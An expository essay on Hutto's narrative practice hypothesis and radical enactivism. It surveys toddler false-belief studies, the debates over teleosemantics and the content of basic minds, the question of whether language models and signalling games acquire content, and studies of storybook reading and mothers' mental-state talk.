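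The participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of its two exits. In four practice films, the mouse hid in one box and the bear followed it out of the correct exit. In the test films, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either saw this move or missed everything the mouse did after entering the tunnel. The bear then went into the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds while the researchers recorded which exit each participant watched.

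A viewer who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear has seen the move. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, gives the full results. The percentages below follow from the team's statistical model and show how much of the time spent looking at the two exits went to the mouse's exit, where 50% would be chance:

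| | Bear saw the mouse move | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as the researchers had predicted, but the toddlers did the opposite, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear could not know where the mouse was. The toddlers' age made no clear difference. They had looked ahead correctly in the practice films, so this time the researchers could not attribute the result to a general failure to anticipate.

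The toddlers' eye movements suggest that they may have lost track of what the bear had seen because the scene was too busy. While the mouse changed boxes in front of the bear, adults often glanced back and forth between the two animals, but toddlers mostly watched the mouse. The team also suggests a more generous explanation, that the toddlers knew the bear was ignorant and expected the mouse to give it a signal. The team has no direct evidence for this and draws no firm conclusion about what toddlers understand.

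The result does not support the view that toddlers readily track false beliefs, since they did not show even the simpler distinction in the predicted way. It gives Hutto only weak support, because toddlers who could follow a simpler film might pass. It is also slightly awkward for interaction theory, which holds that one-year-olds already notice what other people are looking at. An interaction theorist can reply that the toddlers only watched the bear and could not interact with it. This reply would be more convincing if toddlers reliably did better in interactive tasks, but some attempts to replicate studies in which toddlers helped a mistaken adult have also failed.

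Positive results continue to appear. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, describes three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. A character wanted one of two toys in separate boxes, and the toys were swapped while the character was away. One onlooker then opened the box that now held the wanted toy, and another opened its original box. When the onlookers had missed the swap, the toddlers favoured the one who opened the original box and so seemed to be trying to help. If this finding holds up, toddlers can take someone's mistake into account when they judge an attempt to help, which is more than noticing that the person hasn't seen something.

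### Responding to a belief without attributing one

Hutto's answer to results like these is his 2017 proposal that young children engage in "mind-minding". On this view, they keep track of another person's attitudes and respond to them, without having the concept of belief or attributing a belief with any particular content. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes is more sceptical and thinks that general processes of attention and learning could explain the infants' behaviour. Apperly and Butterfill suggest that infants have a fast but limited theory of mind, which adults still use alongside a more flexible one.

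Using the idea of mind-minding, Hutto could accept that a toddler responds appropriately to someone with a false belief. But he could reinterpret any success in this way. To make the idea testable, he would have to say what a child who merely responds to beliefs should be unable to do.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer a version of the distinction that is easier to test. They think belief understanding begins as a practical ability to deal with someone who is misinformed, and that it is only at preschool age that children can step back, judge that the person is wrong, and predict what that person will do in a situation the children are not part of. On this account, a toddler might hand an adult the right toy and still give the wrong answer about Maxi.

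Language may also help before children pass the standard tests. In another study from her dissertation, Zimmer and her colleagues recorded the eye movements of 199 children at 27 months and 131 at 36 months. Even the younger group distinguished "know" from "think" and preferred the speaker who sounded certain. This fits Hutto's assumption that understanding belief grows along with language, but it also fits the view that children attach new words to concepts they already have.

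### Where interaction runs out

The semiotician Paolucci tries to close the gap between interaction and stories by broadening the idea of narrative. He argues that interaction already has a narrative logic, which babies and some animals grasp without language, and that this logic explains infants' success on false-belief tasks. This makes development more continuous but weakens Hutto's hypothesis. If a game of peekaboo counts as a narrative, then taking part in narratives can't be what teaches children to explain actions by beliefs and desires, because babies who play peekaboo can't do that.

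In his 2008 paper on limited engagements, Hutto argues that accounts of embodied interaction can't explain how we understand people's reasons. A one-year-old may see that her father is trying to open the front door, and may toddle over to help. He might be opening it because he thinks a parcel has arrived and wants to bring it in, or because he thinks the cat is outside and wants to feed it. Since he would turn the handle the same way in either case, she can't learn his reason by watching his hands or following his gaze.

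## Tree rings and frogs: the argument that basic minds have no content

The one-year-old who toddles over to help her father with the front door is responding to what he is trying to do. Many cognitive scientists would explain this by saying that her brain represents the door, her father and his goal. Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, argue that it need not represent anything, because basic minds, which don't depend on language or shared symbolic practices, have no content. With some refinements from their second book, *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), the argument runs roughly as follows:

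1. A state has content only if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.
2. Naturalists, who want to explain the mind using only what the sciences already recognise, can best hope to build content out of correlation, structural resemblance and biological function.
3. Correlation and resemblance do not amount to content.
4. Adding biological function supplies a standard of success and failure, but not one of truth.
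5. We can explain what basic minds do without supposing that they have content.
6. Naturalists should therefore conclude that basic minds have no content.

Someone who accepts the first four steps could give up naturalism instead and treat content as a basic feature of the world. Roberts (2013), reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, compares this option to David Chalmers's view that conscious experience is natural but irreducible. Hutto and Myin prefer to keep naturalism.

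### What tree rings lack

A tree in a seasonal climate usually adds one ring a year, so a forester can count the rings on a stump to find out how old the tree was. In this sense the rings carry information about the age. Information theory measures such a connection by how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If R is the number of rings, A is the age and H stands for uncertainty, the information they share is:

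*I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R) = H(R) − H(R | A)*

Here H(A | R) is the uncertainty about the age that remains once someone knows the number of rings. Swapping A and R gives the same result, so the age carries as much information about the rings as the rings do about the age. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, note that Hutto emphasised this symmetry in 2008. Representation isn't symmetrical, because the forester's belief represents the tree without the tree representing the belief.

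Rings also can't be mistaken. After a severe drought a tree may not add a ring, and a forester who counts the rings will then get the age wrong, but the error is the forester's. Froese (2014), also reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, explains that the rings are informative only to someone who knows how rings relate to age.

Hutto and Myin call the resulting difficulty the hard problem of content. A naturalist who starts from correlation has to explain where truth and falsity come from, because correlation doesn't include them. Roberts complains that they overlook Jerry Fodor's attempt to repair the correlational approach. On Fodor's theory, a horse on a dark night may trigger the thought "cow", but the thought is still about cows, because horses wouldn't trigger it unless cows did. This pattern of causes is more complicated than the one connecting tree rings with age, but Fodor would still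 have to show why it makes anything true or false.

### A frog, a fly and a pellet

Frogs snap at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things, such as a pellet flicked past them. It seems natural to say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, which would mean that some state inside the frog was false.

Teleosemantics tries to justify this kind of description by appealing to biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because ancestral hearts that did so kept animals alive, and a diseased heart still has that function when it fails. But hearts don't represent anything, so a theory of content needs more than function. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) defends the philosopher Ruth Millikan's proposal, which adds a sender and a receiver that evolved together, with a signal passing between them. In the frog, the visual system sends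 a signal to the system that shoots out the tongue. The receiver's function is to catch food, and it normally succeeds only if there is a fly where the tongue goes. The signal is therefore supposed to correspond to a fly being there, so it is true if there is one and false if the target is only a shadow or a pellet.

Mann and Pain think this avoids the problem with tree rings. Rings didn't evolve to inform anyone, so they can't be false. On Millikan's theory, truth is also different from working properly. If a nerve misfires while a fly is in the right place, the signal is true by accident. When a pellet goes past, the visual system may work as it evolved to and still send a false signal.

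This explains in outline how the signal could be a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats what fixes the signal's particular content as a separate question, and here Hutto and Myin borrow an objection from Fodor. The flies in a frog's pond are both food and small, dark, moving things. Frogs that caught them survived, however we describe what they caught. As Fodor put it, in a line quoted in Thompson's (2018) review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Darwin "cares how many flies you eat, but not what description you eat them under". Yet the description decides whether the frog was wrong about the pellet, because the signal was false if it means "fly" or "food" but true if it means "small dark moving thing".

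Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin ask too much of a theory of content. They argue that it must explain how a state can be true or false, but needn't explain how someone can represent one thing in two different ways. Suppose Fred doesn't know that Mark Twain is his neighbour Sam Clemens. He hardly cares when he reads that Twain has died, but is upset when he hears that Clemens has died. Many philosophers conclude that Fred's two beliefs differ in content. On Millikan's view, the beliefs have the same content, and Fred has two separate mental files on one man.

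This works better for Twain than for the frog. Since Twain is Clemens, Fred's beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances. But the pellet shows that a signal meaning "fly" can be false when one meaning "small dark moving thing" is true, so Millikan still has to choose between them. She can do so by looking at the receiver. Snapping helped ancestral frogs because it caught them food, not because the food was dark. On this account, a signal triggered by the pellet is false, though the account favours "food" over "fly" as the signal's meaning.

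Hutto and Myin have a more basic objection: even a well-chosen content would explain nothing further. In *Truly Enactive Emotion*, Hutto says that function gives us a state that certain things reliably cause, that tends to produce certain behaviour, and that evolved because it does both. Such a state has the function of guiding the frog's tongue, but it doesn't follow that it also has the function of representing that a fly is there. A mousetrap can also succeed by accident, if someone bumps the table just as a mouse arrives, but nobody supposes that the trap had a true representation of the mouse.

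They think the missing element is a standard that someone can recognise as independent of their own success. A person who shouts that there is a fly can take the claim back on discovering that it was a pellet. A frog may stop snapping after swallowing several pellets, but it has made no claim to take back. Mann and Pain answer that critics who ask for more than Millikan provides rarely say what else truth requires, and that even a commitment to independent standards might rest on functions, including those that come from learning or culture. Step 4 therefore holds only on a demanding view of truth. Mann and Pain also worry that the dispute is partly verbal, because both sides give the same account of what happens inside the frog.

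### Keeping the directedness

Hutto and Myin keep most of teleosemantics under a new name, teleosemiotics. The frog's visual system evolved to set off its tongue when flies are near, so the frog is directed at flies, and it fails when it swallows a pellet. They call this basic directedness Ur-intentionality, since "intentionality" is the philosophical term for the mind's directedness at things. They drop the claim that the frog represents the fly as a fly, as food, or as being there.

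| | Tree rings | A frog snapping at a fly | An adult thinking that a fly has landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates with something | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is directed at something and can fail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Represents things as being so | No | No | Yes |

Adults appear in the last column only when their thinking depends on language or other public symbols. Much of what they do, such as catching a ball, belongs in the same category as the frog's behavior. Hutto and Myin accept that things look and feel a certain way to creatures with basic minds. They deny only that this amounts to representing that something is the case.

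Thompson objects to the definition of content in step 1. Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, use "content" more broadly for how a thing appears to a creature, such as a fly's appearing to a frog as food. Thompson thinks that a creature can't be directed at a thing that doesn't appear to it in some way, and that Hutto and Myin give no argument to the contrary. Since Hutto and Myin allow that things do appear to animals, some of this disagreement is about the word "content". The definition in step 1 can stand, but the conclusion is then only that basic minds contain nothing true or false, which still distinguishes them from beliefs.

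Abramova and Villalobos argue that if it is anthropomorphic to credit a frog with content, it is also anthropomorphic to credit it with directedness. Water mixes with wine and not with oil, and a candle flame is kept going by a chemical process sustained by its own products, but neither is aiming at anything. Hutto and Myin can deny that the flame is directed at anything because no history of natural selection explains it. But this answer weakens one of their objections to teleosemantics, that content fixed by evolutionary history can't cause the frog's tongue to move, since a target fixed by the same history can't cause it to move either. Both the content and the target help explain why frogs have this reflex, but not how it works.

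### Maps, songs and neurons

A defender of content can appeal to resemblance as well as correlation. A street map guides a visitor because its lines resemble the layout of the streets, and it is inaccurate where they don't. If animals have brain structures that guide them in this way, those structures might be accurate or inaccurate long before language exists. Philosophers call them structural representations. The usual example is the rat's hippocampus, which neuroscientists often describe as a map. Different cells in it fire when the rat is in different places.

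Hutto and Myin reply that structural resemblance is common in nature and doesn't set a standard of accuracy by itself. The widths of tree rings, for example, often match the sequence of wet and dry years, but a narrow ring caused by disease in a wet year isn't an inaccurate weather report. A street map can be inaccurate because people make it and use it as a map.

The neuroscientist Eric Thomson, responding online to Hutto and Myin, accepts that resemblance is not enough for representation, since otherwise a tree's shadow would represent the time. He thinks a brain state that resembles something represents it if the state also has the function of matching it and the animal uses the state to control its behaviour. His best example is birdsong. A young songbird may hear an adult's song months before it starts to sing. It sings badly at first, but over time it comes closer to the song it heard.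 Birds deafened before they start practising never get it right. Some neurons respond to a recording of the adult's song before the young bird can sing it. Thomson concludes that the bird has stored a template and is correcting the difference between the template and what it hears itself sing.

Myin answers that hearing the adult changes the young bird's brain in a specific way that shapes its later practice. He thinks this explanation doesn't require the brain to represent what the song was like. He has a point about errors during practice, since a wrong note fails to match the template but doesn't make the template false. But if the bird misheard the adult, then practised perfectly and ended up with the wrong song, the simplest explanation is that its template was inaccurate. Myin could redescribe this as an unusual cause with an unusual effect, but that would leave out the connection between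 the template's mismatch with the adult's song and the bird's failure to learn it.

Neuroscience as a whole relies on talk of representation. Thomson mentions memory tasks in which a person sees something, such as a red square, and learns only after a delay which movement to make. Some neurons stay active through the delay, and their activity depends on what the person saw, so it can't simply be preparation for a movement. In *Being clear on content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) argues that Hutto's approach leaves no room for this sort of content, which is central to cognitive science and needn't involve beliefs or desires.

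In *Neural representations not needed* (2014), Hutto and Myin give the general reply that established scientific practice does not show that neural states have content. They also warn against treating information as a commodity that the brain picks up, stores and passes around. On their account, the brain is sensitive to correlations, and this sensitivity guides the animal. Thomson responds that information is a measured quantity, and that he needs only correlation, biological function and control of behaviour. If that is all neuroscientists mean by "representation", Hutto and Myin can accept their results and object only to the word.

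The dispute may still be about more than the word. *Behaviourism Redux* cites the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's slogan that there is "no computation without representation", and concludes that looking for contentless directedness means abandoning the computational approach to the mind. Hutto and Myin also think the choice could bear on whether brains compute. So step 5 survives the general appeal to scientific success, but the birdsong case counts against it. Hutto and Myin have shown that this case can be described without content, but not that such a description explains as much as one with content.

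### Content in a whole system

In his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Mohan Matthen agrees that correlation is not content but says that Hutto and Myin infer too much from this when they conclude that a theory of content must find some richer kind of information. He thinks ordinary correlation may be enough, provided the states carrying the information belong to the right sort of system.

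Suppose Sally believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off. If her beliefs merely correlated with the facts, nothing would ensure that she did. She draws the conclusion because her mind handles beliefs in ways that follow the logic of what they are about, and Matthen thinks this organisation gives them content. He sees the same organisation in perception. Some cells may respond to circles, lines and ovals, while an area specialised for faces responds only when those shapes form a face.

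This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from step 3 to the conclusion. States that merely correlate with things might together form a system that has content, just as bricks that can't shelter anyone can form a house. But organisation alone doesn't seem to be enough for content. A bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys implements the logic of "and", yet nothing in it is true or false. Matthen himself favours a teleosemantic account of the information involved, so his proposal leads back to the dispute over step 4.

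Matthen's objection to step 5 is stronger. Hutto and Myin were encouraged by robots of the 1980s and 1990s, such as Rodney Brooks's, which avoided obstacles without storing a map of the room. Matthen points out that animals learn, even the sea hare, which has only about 20,000 neurons. A dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock will sit by its bowl, pester its owner and slobber. Since one learned association controls all of this, Matthen argues that the dog must have stored it as a distinct representation and not just acquired a new reflex. Hutto and Myin can call it an embodied expectation without content, but they would then have to explain how a single expectation produces such varied behaviour, and robots that store nothing offer little help with that explanation.

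### From the brain to the animal

Alva Noë is an enactivist too, and doesn't think that pictures or sentences in the head explain perception. In *The enactive approach* (2021) he nevertheless accuses Hutto and Myin of "reductionism and eliminativism". He mainly objects to the move from step 5 to step 6, where they infer that a creature's responses have no content because we can explain how it keeps track of an object without positing inner structures that represent it. Noë replies that a dog might see where a ball went even if nothing in its brain stood for the ball. He thinks the inference works only if whatever an animal experiences must be represented inside its head, an assumption enactivists are supposed to reject.

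Hutto and Myin can close this gap by applying the argument to whole animals. If correlation and function can't make a brain state true or false, they can't make the frog's response true or false either. The inference then depends on step 4, so the doubts about that step apply here too.

Noë also says that on Hutto and Myin's view, nothing in the world shows up for an animal without language, and that they turn organisms into robots triggered by stimuli. Hutto and Myin reply in *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world* that they reject none of the three things in the title. The charge that they eliminate directedness fails, since they explicitly keep it, and Noë himself doubts that perceptual experience is representational. The charge of reductionism is harder to dismiss, because they explain the frog's directedness by its ancestors' history and by correlations with flies, but say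 little about what makes the fly matter to this frog now. Froese similarly complains that they never explain what an organism's interests are.

Roberts raises a related problem about perception. When someone tilts a plate, the shape it projects to the eye narrows, but we still see a round plate. Roberts thinks radical enactivism implies that only skilled language users can see such constant properties. Illusions are also difficult for radical enactivism to explain. The usual explanation of why two equal lines look unequal is that visual experience represents them inaccurately. Hutto and Myin reject this because they think it credits experience with a kind of content that depends on sophisticated powers of interpretation. Roberts infers that, on their view, creatures with only basic minds could not have illusions. Hutto and Myin could say that an animal that picks the smaller of two pieces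 of food, because of how they are arranged, has failed to get what it was after, but this doesn't describe how the food looked to the animal.

Critics have also asked why adult thought should escape the argument. Hutto and Myin say that adult thought gets its content from shared practices that involve language. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses them of applying a double standard to language and basic minds. Alksnis (2016), reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, points out that learning to use chopsticks is also a social practice, yet it doesn't appear to give anyone's movements content.

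## How content could arise from minds that have none

Hutto and Myin can agree with Alksnis about chopsticks. A mother may correct how her son holds them, but he hasn't said anything false. On Hutto and Myin's account, a social practice gives people contentful thoughts only if it uses public symbols and holds what people say with them to standards of truth.

This account grew out of work Hutto did with the philosopher Glenda Satne. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, try to remove a circle from neo-pragmatism, the view that content comes from shared practices. To join a practice, someone has to recognise other people, pick up what they do and notice when she has gone wrong. If all of this takes contentful thought, the practice can't be where content comes from. Hutto and Myin trace the puzzle to three claims:

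1. Taking part in social practices requires cognition.
2. Cognition requires intentionality, or directedness.
3. Intentionality requires content.

They reject the third. If a frog can be directed at a fly without representing it, a baby can be directed at a face or a cup without representing anything, and that may be enough for her to start joining in.

### From reaching to saying something false

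A baby girl who reaches for a cup can miss it, but she isn't right or wrong about anything. If the cup is too far away, she may open and close her outstretched hand. After her father has responded a few times by passing her the cup, she makes the movement in order to get it.

The girl also starts to conform. The philosopher John Haugeland, whose work Hutto and Satne build on, pointed out that people copy those around them and discourage anyone who deviates. She says "cup" when her family does, and if she calls a bowl a cup, her father says "bowl" and she copies him.

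Suppose she then learns to say "empty" when she wants more milk. At first this may be only a request, which her father can grant or refuse. It becomes a claim when they judge whether she is right by checking what is in the cup. Her father looks inside, finds some milk and says, "No, look." He might have given her a refill anyway, so what she said can be false even when it gets her what she wants. Hutto and Myin describe this with a phrase from the philosopher Huw Price, saying that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves".

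| What the girl does | How it can go wrong | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the cup | She misses | No |
| Opens and closes her hand | Nobody passes her the cup | No |
| Calls a bowl "cup", as a habit she has copied | Her family uses another word | Not yet |
| Claims that the cup is empty | There is milk in it | Yes |

The boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests, and Hutto and Myin offer only a broad outline of how children cross them.

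The account fills a gap in the narrative practice hypothesis. Hutto held that giving reasons requires, among other things, being able to represent the contents of beliefs and desires, but he did not claim that stories teach this ability. A girl who can claim that the cup is empty can use the same sentence to say that her father thinks the cup is empty. Stories can then show her how such a belief combines with a desire to explain why he went to the fridge.

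*Evolving Enactivism* also uses stories to explain autobiographical memory. Hutto and Myin argue that remembering how to drink from a cup needs no content, but that remembering having spilled one does, because it involves a judgement about the past. They think children can't make such judgements about their own lives until they have learned to narrate, and they reject the weaker view that narrative only improves an autobiographical memory children already have. Scrub jays make Hutto and Myin's view harder to accept. When the birds go back for perishable food, they take account of how long ago they hid it, so something close to memory for particular events can exist without stories. Hutto and Myin can reply that the bird keeps track of its food without representing the hiding as past.

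### Is a word only a better gesture?

Hutto and Myin say that minds with content differ in kind from minds without it. They call the change a "kink" rather than a break because it involved no evolutionary leap and people keep their basic abilities when they acquire language. Moyal-Sharrock (2019), in *From Deed to Word*, accepts that basic cognition lacks content but sees no kink.

Moyal-Sharrock relies on the philosopher John Canfield, who kept a diary of his daughter Zoe's first words and described three stages. First, babies and caregivers engage in natural exchanges, such as reaching and handing over. Then a baby whose arms go up whenever an adult lifts her may start raising them to ask for a lift, which makes the movement a gesture. Finally, the child says "up" instead. Young chimpanzees reach the second stage. A mother lifts her infant's arm to groom underneath it, and one 11-month-old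 sat down in front of his mother, raised his arm and got groomed. Moyal-Sharrock argues that the word takes over the gesture's function, so nothing fundamentally new has happened. She follows Wittgenstein, who thought that adults teach a crying child "new pain-behaviour" when they teach her to say that something hurts.

The radical enactivist reply, *Keeping cognition kinky*, argues that creatures capable of full contentful thought differ qualitatively from those that aren't, and that the elaboration of earlier forms of cognition can't alone explain how these differences arose.

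The cup example supports the first claim. Moyal-Sharrock argues convincingly that a request like "up" can replace a gesture, but it is harder to find a gesture that "it's empty" replaces. The girl could tip the cup to show her father the inside, but then he would see for himself whether there is milk in it, whereas her sentence can be false. This difference could still have developed gradually. People may have slowly come to accept shells as payment, with no first day on which shells were money, yet a shell that pays a debt is a different kind of thing from one on a necklace.

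The second claim is weaker because each step in Hutto and Myin's own outline looks like an elaboration of the one before. They need to say which step could not have been an elaboration of the previous one.

Moyal-Sharrock also argues that other animals already use symbols and misrepresent things. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the calls don't resemble the predators. Small male fall field crickets produce courtship calls that make them seem bigger. If such a call is literally false, there is content without any practice of correcting claims, which would threaten Hutto and Myin's view of basic minds as well as the kink. But an animal can mislead another without stating anything false, as a harmless hoverfly does when its wasp-like stripes put birds off.

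### Learning without a teacher

Tomasz Korbak (2019) argues against Hutto and Myin in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content* that a system can acquire contentful representations without social practice, through unsupervised learning, in which no outside teacher labels the right answers. He adds that their account of social practice depends on an equivalent process.

In *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, Hutto (2018) argues against the usual version of predictive processing, on which the brain guesses at the causes of its sensory signals. He asks how the brain could start guessing, since to guess that a cup caused a signal, it seems to need a contentful hypothesis about cups already. The philosopher Andy Clark answers that the brain can acquire its hypotheses by trying to predict its signals, a process he calls "bootstrap heaven" and Hutto calls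 "bootstrap hell".

One of Korbak's illustrations is the neural language model. A simple version learns by predicting the next word in a text. Given "She turned the cup over and nothing came out, because it was", the model assigns a probability *p* to every word it knows. If the next word is "empty", its error is:

*error = −log₂ p(empty)*

A model that gave "empty" a probability of 0.1 has an error of about 3.3 bits, while one that gave it 0.8 has an error of about 0.3. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce that error, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. The settings are random at first, the model has no hypotheses about cups, and nobody labels any cup as full or empty. But internal states that differ between full and empty cups improve the predictions, so training tends to produce them, and the model ends up with something that works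 like a hypothesis about whether a cup is full.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) describes an experiment of this type, in which researchers trained a model only to predict the next symbol in computer programs. They then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to infer from the model's internal activity what state a program would be in as it ran. In the second half of training, the model was better at generating correct programs when the probe was more accurate. To check whether the model was just retrieving stored states, the researchers looked at programs shorter than any in the training data.

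The researchers call what the probe measures "semantic content". Hutto and Myin would say that the probe measures correlation, which tree rings have too. The model's states also improve its predictions, but it's not obvious that they are about cups or programs. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to the lists of numbers that some models use for words. He concludes that these lists have descriptive content, but that it concerns the contexts in which the words appear. The numbers for "empty" would then describe the contexts of that word, not the state of any cup. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests looking at cases where the content of a text conflicts with its word statistics, to see which the system follows.

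A radical enactivist can also point out that the text language models learn from was produced by a human practice. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which models pick up. People wrote "empty" near "cup" because they were making claims about cups and correcting one another. The model's learning therefore depended on that practice, even though it had no teacher. Whether the model thereby joins the practice is a separate question.

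### Signals that nobody designed

That answer doesn't work against Korbak's other illustration, because that illustration involves no text. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied signalling games, which David Lewis had introduced in 1969. In one such game, a sender sees whether a cup is full or empty and shows a red or a blue light. A receiver sees only the light, and either pours or doesn't. Both get a reward if the receiver pours into an empty cup or leaves a full one alone.

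The players can learn using only urns of balls. The sender has one urn for "full" and one for "empty", each with a red and a blue ball. The receiver has an urn for each colour of light, with one ball for pouring and one for not pouring. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts accordingly and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. If the sender drew red for an empty cup and the receiver poured, the chance of a red light for the next empty cup rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Mathematicians have proved that, if full and empty cups are equally common, the players will almost surely end up with a reliable code, though which colour goes with which state is a matter of chance.

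Skyrms measures what a signal conveys by how much it changes the probabilities:

*information in red about "empty" = log₂ [P(empty | red) / P(empty)]*

At the start, both probabilities are 1/2, so the result is 0 bits. Once red appears only with empty cups, the result is log₂ (1 ÷ 1/2), or 1 bit, and neither player needed any thoughts about cups.

This explains how a signal can become informative, but not how it can be true or false. Suppose one red light in ten now comes with a full cup. P(empty | red) falls to 0.9 and the information red carries falls to about 0.85 bits, but on this measure none of the red lights is false. To call a red light with a full cup false, Korbak could say that red has the function of indicating empty cups, because its link to empty cups explains why the players kept using it. But this is Millikan's theory again, and Hutto and Myin deny that having such a function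 makes a signal true or false.

Hutto and Myin have a further answer if the senders and receivers are parts of a brain. They cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argued in 2012 that a neuron could receive only "vanishingly little" content because it can do so little with a signal, and that whole organisms are much better candidates for receivers.

Korbak may have a less demanding notion of content than Hutto does. Unsupervised learning could plausibly produce the belief-free sort of content that Coelho Mollo defends, but having such content is different from making a claim that one can withdraw. Korbak's second charge is more damaging, because Hutto and Myin think that people without contentful thoughts once developed them, and so they can't object to bootstrapping as such. They have to explain what people can achieve by correcting one another that a learning system cannot achieve on its own.

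### The first corrections

A girl growing up today can learn from a father who already has thoughts about cups, so explaining how she comes to have such thoughts is not circular. It is harder to explain how the first speakers came to have them, because they had nobody with such thoughts to learn from.

Some correction requires no contentful thought. If a puppy bites too hard, its playmate yelps and stops playing, and the puppy learns to bite more gently. Early humans might similarly have scowled at a companion whose leopard call sent them up a tree for nothing, without thinking that the call was false. But scowling at useless or unusual calls only enforces usefulness or custom, and neither is a standard of truth. If a whole group gives the leopard call at a spotted log, the one member who correctly stays silent is breaking the custom.

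To get from custom to truth, the group would need a way for the dissenter to get the others to give up their call. She might lead them to the log, after which they stop calling. On Hutto and Myin's view, seeing a log takes no content, so the group could do this without contentful thoughts. If people customarily challenged calls and went to look, and began to give up calls that failed the test, the practice would resemble the one in which the father says "No, look."

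So the account need not be circular, but it leaves open the hard question of whether the group took the log to show that the call was *wrong* or just changed its behaviour after seeing the log. To treat the call as wrong, its members seem to need some grasp of what the call meant. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, complains that radical enactivists assume the move from directedness to content instead of explaining it, and that they don't describe the mechanisms of conformity in detail. He would explain the move using ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive opportunities for action, and social norms that don't depend on descriptions. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, had already proposed a different account of the contentless starting point, based on skilled responsiveness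 to opportunities for action.

Hutto and Myin answer the charge of a double standard by saying that their rivals try to build content from too little. They themselves draw on anthropology, developmental psychology, comparative psychology and social neuroscience, an approach they call relaxed naturalism. This lets them use more evidence, but much of it concerns people who already make claims or children whose parents do, so it doesn't yet show how the first claims arose.

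*Content, Control and Display* (2015) proposes the reverse order, in which our ancestors first evolved more complex ways of controlling their behaviour with internal representations, and the practice of interpreting one another grew out of these. This would avoid the problem of the first corrections, but it would attribute content to minds that Hutto and Myin call basic. It would be compatible with the narrative practice hypothesis, since a child who already had contentful thoughts might still need stories to learn how beliefs and desires combine into reasons.

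## Storybook reading and talk about minds: what the studies found

The narrative practice hypothesis makes claims that psychologists can check, whether or not a young child's thoughts have content. If Hutto is right, the stories and conversations around children should be full of people acting for reasons. Children who get more of these stories and conversations should understand reasons sooner, and extra practice should help. Psychologists were already studying these questions before Hutto proposed the hypothesis, but they nearly always tested whether children understood false beliefs.

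### What picture books contain

In *Young children's storybooks as a source of mental state information*, Dyer, Shatz and Wellman (2000) searched 90 books for references to mental states. Half the books were for three- and four-year-olds and half for five- and six-year-olds. In both groups, the text referred to a mental state about once every three sentences, and about half of those references were of a kind that had not yet appeared in the book. The books for older children were longer, so they contained more references and a wider variety.

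The count casts doubt on Tollefsen's view that children's books contain few mental words other than emotion words, since a handful of emotion words could hardly supply so much variety. But it doesn't settle her main point, which was about reasons. "The bear wants honey. The rabbit thinks it will rain" contains as many mental verbs as the sentence about Little Red Riding Hood's basket, but it doesn't explain anyone's actions. Testing her claim about reasons would require counting the places where a belief and a desire together explain an action.

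Another finding suggests how books could convey reasons without stating them. In over a third of the books, the words and pictures together conveyed situational irony, as when a picture shows a wolf in the bed while the text has the girl greeting her grandmother. A child who gets the joke has noticed that the girl is acting on a mistake. The pictures alone rarely conveyed the mental states that the text mentioned, so a child who looks through a book without an adult will miss much of what the adult could read out. These books were American, but *Mental state expressions in US and Japanese children's books* (Dyer-Seymour, Shatz and colleagues, 2004) later compared 40 of them with 40 from Japan.

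Children who hear more stories tend to do better on false-belief tasks. Adrian, Clemente and colleagues (2005), in *Parent–child picture-book reading, mothers' mental state language and children's theory of mind*, asked parents how often they read to their children, then had mothers read picture books to 34 four-year-olds. Children scored higher if their parents read to them more often, and also if their mothers used more mental-state words while reading. Other researchers found a similar link for children's films but none for television, which fits Tollefsen's worry about children who spend hours watching it. However, parents who read a lot probably differ from other parents in many ways, and children who already understand people may ask for more stories.

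### Families followed over time

Researchers can partly deal with these problems by testing the same children repeatedly. In a study published in 1999, Janet Astington and Jennifer Jenkins tested 59 three-year-olds three times over seven months. Children with better language did better on later false-belief tasks, even after accounting for their earlier false-belief scores, but those earlier scores did not predict later language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this study among the findings that seem to support Hutto. The support is indirect because Astington and Jenkins measured the children's general language ability, not how many stories or explanations they heard.

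In 2002, Ted Ruffman, Lance Slade and Elena Crowe asked 82 mothers to describe pictures to their young children on three occasions over a year, and recorded what they said. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech*, a recent review, reports that mothers who used more mental-state terms had children who later did better on false-belief tasks. This held after the researchers controlled for the children's age, language and earlier scores, and for the mothers' education. The children's early scores did not predict how their mothers talked later, which suggests that the mothers' talk influenced the children more than the reverse.

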